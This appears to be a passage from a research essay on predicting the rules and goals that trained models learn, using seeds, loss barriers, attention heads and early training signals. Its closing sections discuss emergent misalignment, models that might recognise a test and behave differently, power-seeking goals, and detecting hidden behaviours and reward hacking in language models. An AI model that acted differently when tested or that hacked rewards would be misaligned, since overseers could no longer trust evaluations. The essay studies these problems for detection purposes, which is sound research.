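Before looking inside, a developer would estimate a 67 percent chance that a model from this pipeline follows the English rule. Finding the head raises that estimate to 76 percent, and not finding it lowers it to 40 percent. Checking for the head therefore gives useful evidence, but not enough to certify a model.

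One reason may be that the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every ordinary sentence, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would pass the same test even though that is the wrong rule. Removing the heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so here the sign neither supports the rule nor works against it.

### Which accidents decide the rule

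Li, Kaufmann and colleagues first described the bracket models in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024), and released the weights of all 270. To find out which features of training determine the rule a model learns, they compared models that were otherwise alike. LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads a string one symbol at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. The rule that transformers learned varied with both settings and seed.

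In the later paper, no one-layer transformer learned nesting. Two-layer models usually leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied enormously. Weight decay made runs more alike, but it moved two-layer models towards nesting and the others towards counting. A developer who learned the effect of weight decay from two-layer models would therefore predict the wrong direction for three-layer ones.

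To compare initialization and data order fairly, the researchers kept the settings fixed and looked at the range of scores across three initializations and across three data orders. Changing either one often moved a model's score on the nesting test by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

### Straight paths between models with the same strategy

Another sign comes from comparing the weights of two models directly. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their weights, the mixtures $\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$ form a straight path between them as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The height of the barrier on this path is

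$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss on ordinary data. A value near zero means that every mixture works about as well as the two models do.

Juneja and colleagues found the two groups among the 100 BERT models by measuring such barriers. The loss stayed low along straight paths between the models that relied most on word overlap, and along those between the models that relied on it least, but it rose on paths from one set to the other. The pattern also appeared when they measured loss only on training data, so they could find the groups without a stress test. A model's position relative to the groups predicted its accuracy on the overlap examples much better than the steepness of the loss around it did.

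A developer could infer a new fine-tuned model's strategy by measuring its paths to a few models whose strategies are known. Comparing 100 models with one another took 114 GPU-hours, or about a minute per pair. All the models must start from the same pretrained weights, because separately pretrained networks usually have barriers between them whatever their strategies.

The two-weight model shows why a path without a barrier doesn't prove that two models follow the same rule. Models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) follow different features, yet the weights in every mixture of the two add up to 1 and give zero loss. A barrier doesn't prove that two models follow different rules, either. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $ab$ and the correct output equals the input. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the network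 outputs zero for every input. Juneja and colleagues looked for a related problem, in which two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, and found no sign of it.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the same question in image models. They added small boxes to photographs, whose positions gave away the correct label, and compared models that relied on the boxes with models trained without them. No straight low-loss path connected the two kinds of model, even after the researchers reordered the neurons, though they easily found curved ones. They argue that if the loss still rises along the straight path after such reordering, the two models use different features. However, their models were trained on different data, so they differed more than models that differ only in seed normally would.

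Models also don't always form such groups. Among 48 BERT models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, Juneja and colleagues found only one separated from the rest by clear barriers. It did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences, but a single model is weak evidence. On the language inference task, training BERT's new output layer before the rest of the network shrank the barriers and largely removed the groups.

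### What an early version reveals

If the rule a model learns is settled early in training, a developer could stop a bad run before paying for the rest of the training. Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers between their duplicate-question models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the middle of a group moved further into it as training continued, while some near the edge of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one. An early measurement should therefore be informative for most models but unreliable for borderline ones.

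The bracket models are less encouraging, because a test early in training would often have identified a rule that the finished model did not follow. Early on, the models tended to label every string in the stress test false, as a nesting model does, but few of them kept doing so. Those that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered ordinary strings. Many one-layer models seemed to judge by the first bracket for a while before they switched to counting.

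Before fine-tuning their 278 transformers trained on city locations, Yang and Park measured how well a linear formula could predict the answer to the new task from each model's internal activity. Only 15 of the models later generalized well, and 7 of these were among the 27 on which the formula had worked best. Choosing the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss would have found 2 of the 15. Choosing by the formula is much better than chance, but it would still have missed more than half of the models that generalized well.

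Accuracy on familiar combinations of cities also helped predict which models would generalize, if the researchers measured it early. After the first 4 percent of fine-tuning, models that would later generalize were already learning the task faster. By the end, nearly all the models did well on these combinations, and the difference had mostly disappeared.

### Attempts on language models

Several recent studies predict how fine-tuning will change a language model, but most predict only what different runs have in common. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far a test prompt lies from the harmful training prompts in the base model's internal activity. In all twelve settings it examined, fine-tuned models were more misaligned on the closer prompts. The measurement is made before fine-tuning, so it gives the same forecast for every fine-tuning seed. Brown and Young's predictions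 for maze agents have the same limitation because they are based on the training pipeline.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) uses another run's behaviour, rather than internals, to predict which problems a new post-training run will improve on. The gains of one existing post-trained model predicted this better than any signal from the base model, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for two base models. Part of this correlation arose because both runs' gains were calculated from the same sample of the base model's answers, so an unlucky low base score made both gains look larger. With separate samples, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. A sibling run is useful for predicting effects that the runs share, but not where the new run will differ from its siblings.

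Yang and Park provide more direct evidence that a run's internals determine its later behaviour. While a poor run learned a new task, they also trained it to copy the internal activity of a good run. In a language model with 160 million weights, accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 22 to 40 percent. Keeping the model close to its own original activity instead raised accuracy only to 26 percent. In the city models, copying the good run's outputs gave no improvement, even though it made the two models' predictions more alike. Something inside the good run therefore mattered for later learning and was not apparent from its ordinary outputs. Yang and Park could not identify what it was, and simple summaries of the internal geometry hardly correlated with the results.

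The location of a sign may also change from run to run. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how copies of a 14-million-parameter language model learn to interpret ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly across seeds, but the important attention heads were in different layers. A tester should therefore define a sign by what a head does, as the bracket study did, rather than by where the head is.

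### What the tester needs beforehand

Finding these signs by comparing runs requires examples of both outcomes, so it is impossible if every run learns the same wrong goal. It is almost as difficult if a goal is rare, because one unusual agent among 512 will differ from the others in many ways unrelated to its goal.

Even a known sign has limited value when the fault is rare. In the question-formation models, the head was missing from about 46 percent of models that learned the wrong rule and 15 percent of those that learned the right one. If these rates held in a pipeline where only one run in 100 learned the wrong rule, a model without the head would still have only a 3 percent chance of being faulty.

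The tester also needs a stress test to find out which rule each run in the population follows. They can usually run this test on the deployed model directly, which is simpler and more accurate than relying on an internal sign. I think an internal sign is mainly useful when a direct test would be misleading or too dangerous, for example if the deployed model might recognize the test and behave differently. But then the tester is applying the sign to a model unlike the ones they checked it on.

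Each of these steps is harder for goals. The bracket rules have exact definitions, and the researchers knew what a network must track to follow them. Nobody has a comparable account of what a language model must represent to seek power or please its users. The researchers also expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models, so a sign might be spread over many parts of the network.

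*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries to find behaviour that a single finished model shows only under certain conditions, without examples and without knowing the condition or the behaviour in advance. Its evaluation used a fixed set of 518 groups of prompts, and another language model judged which were relevant. The results were hardest to interpret for reward hacking, because the suspect model's post-training had consisted almost entirely of tasks related to grading. The method could have been detecting that subject rather than a disposition to cheat.
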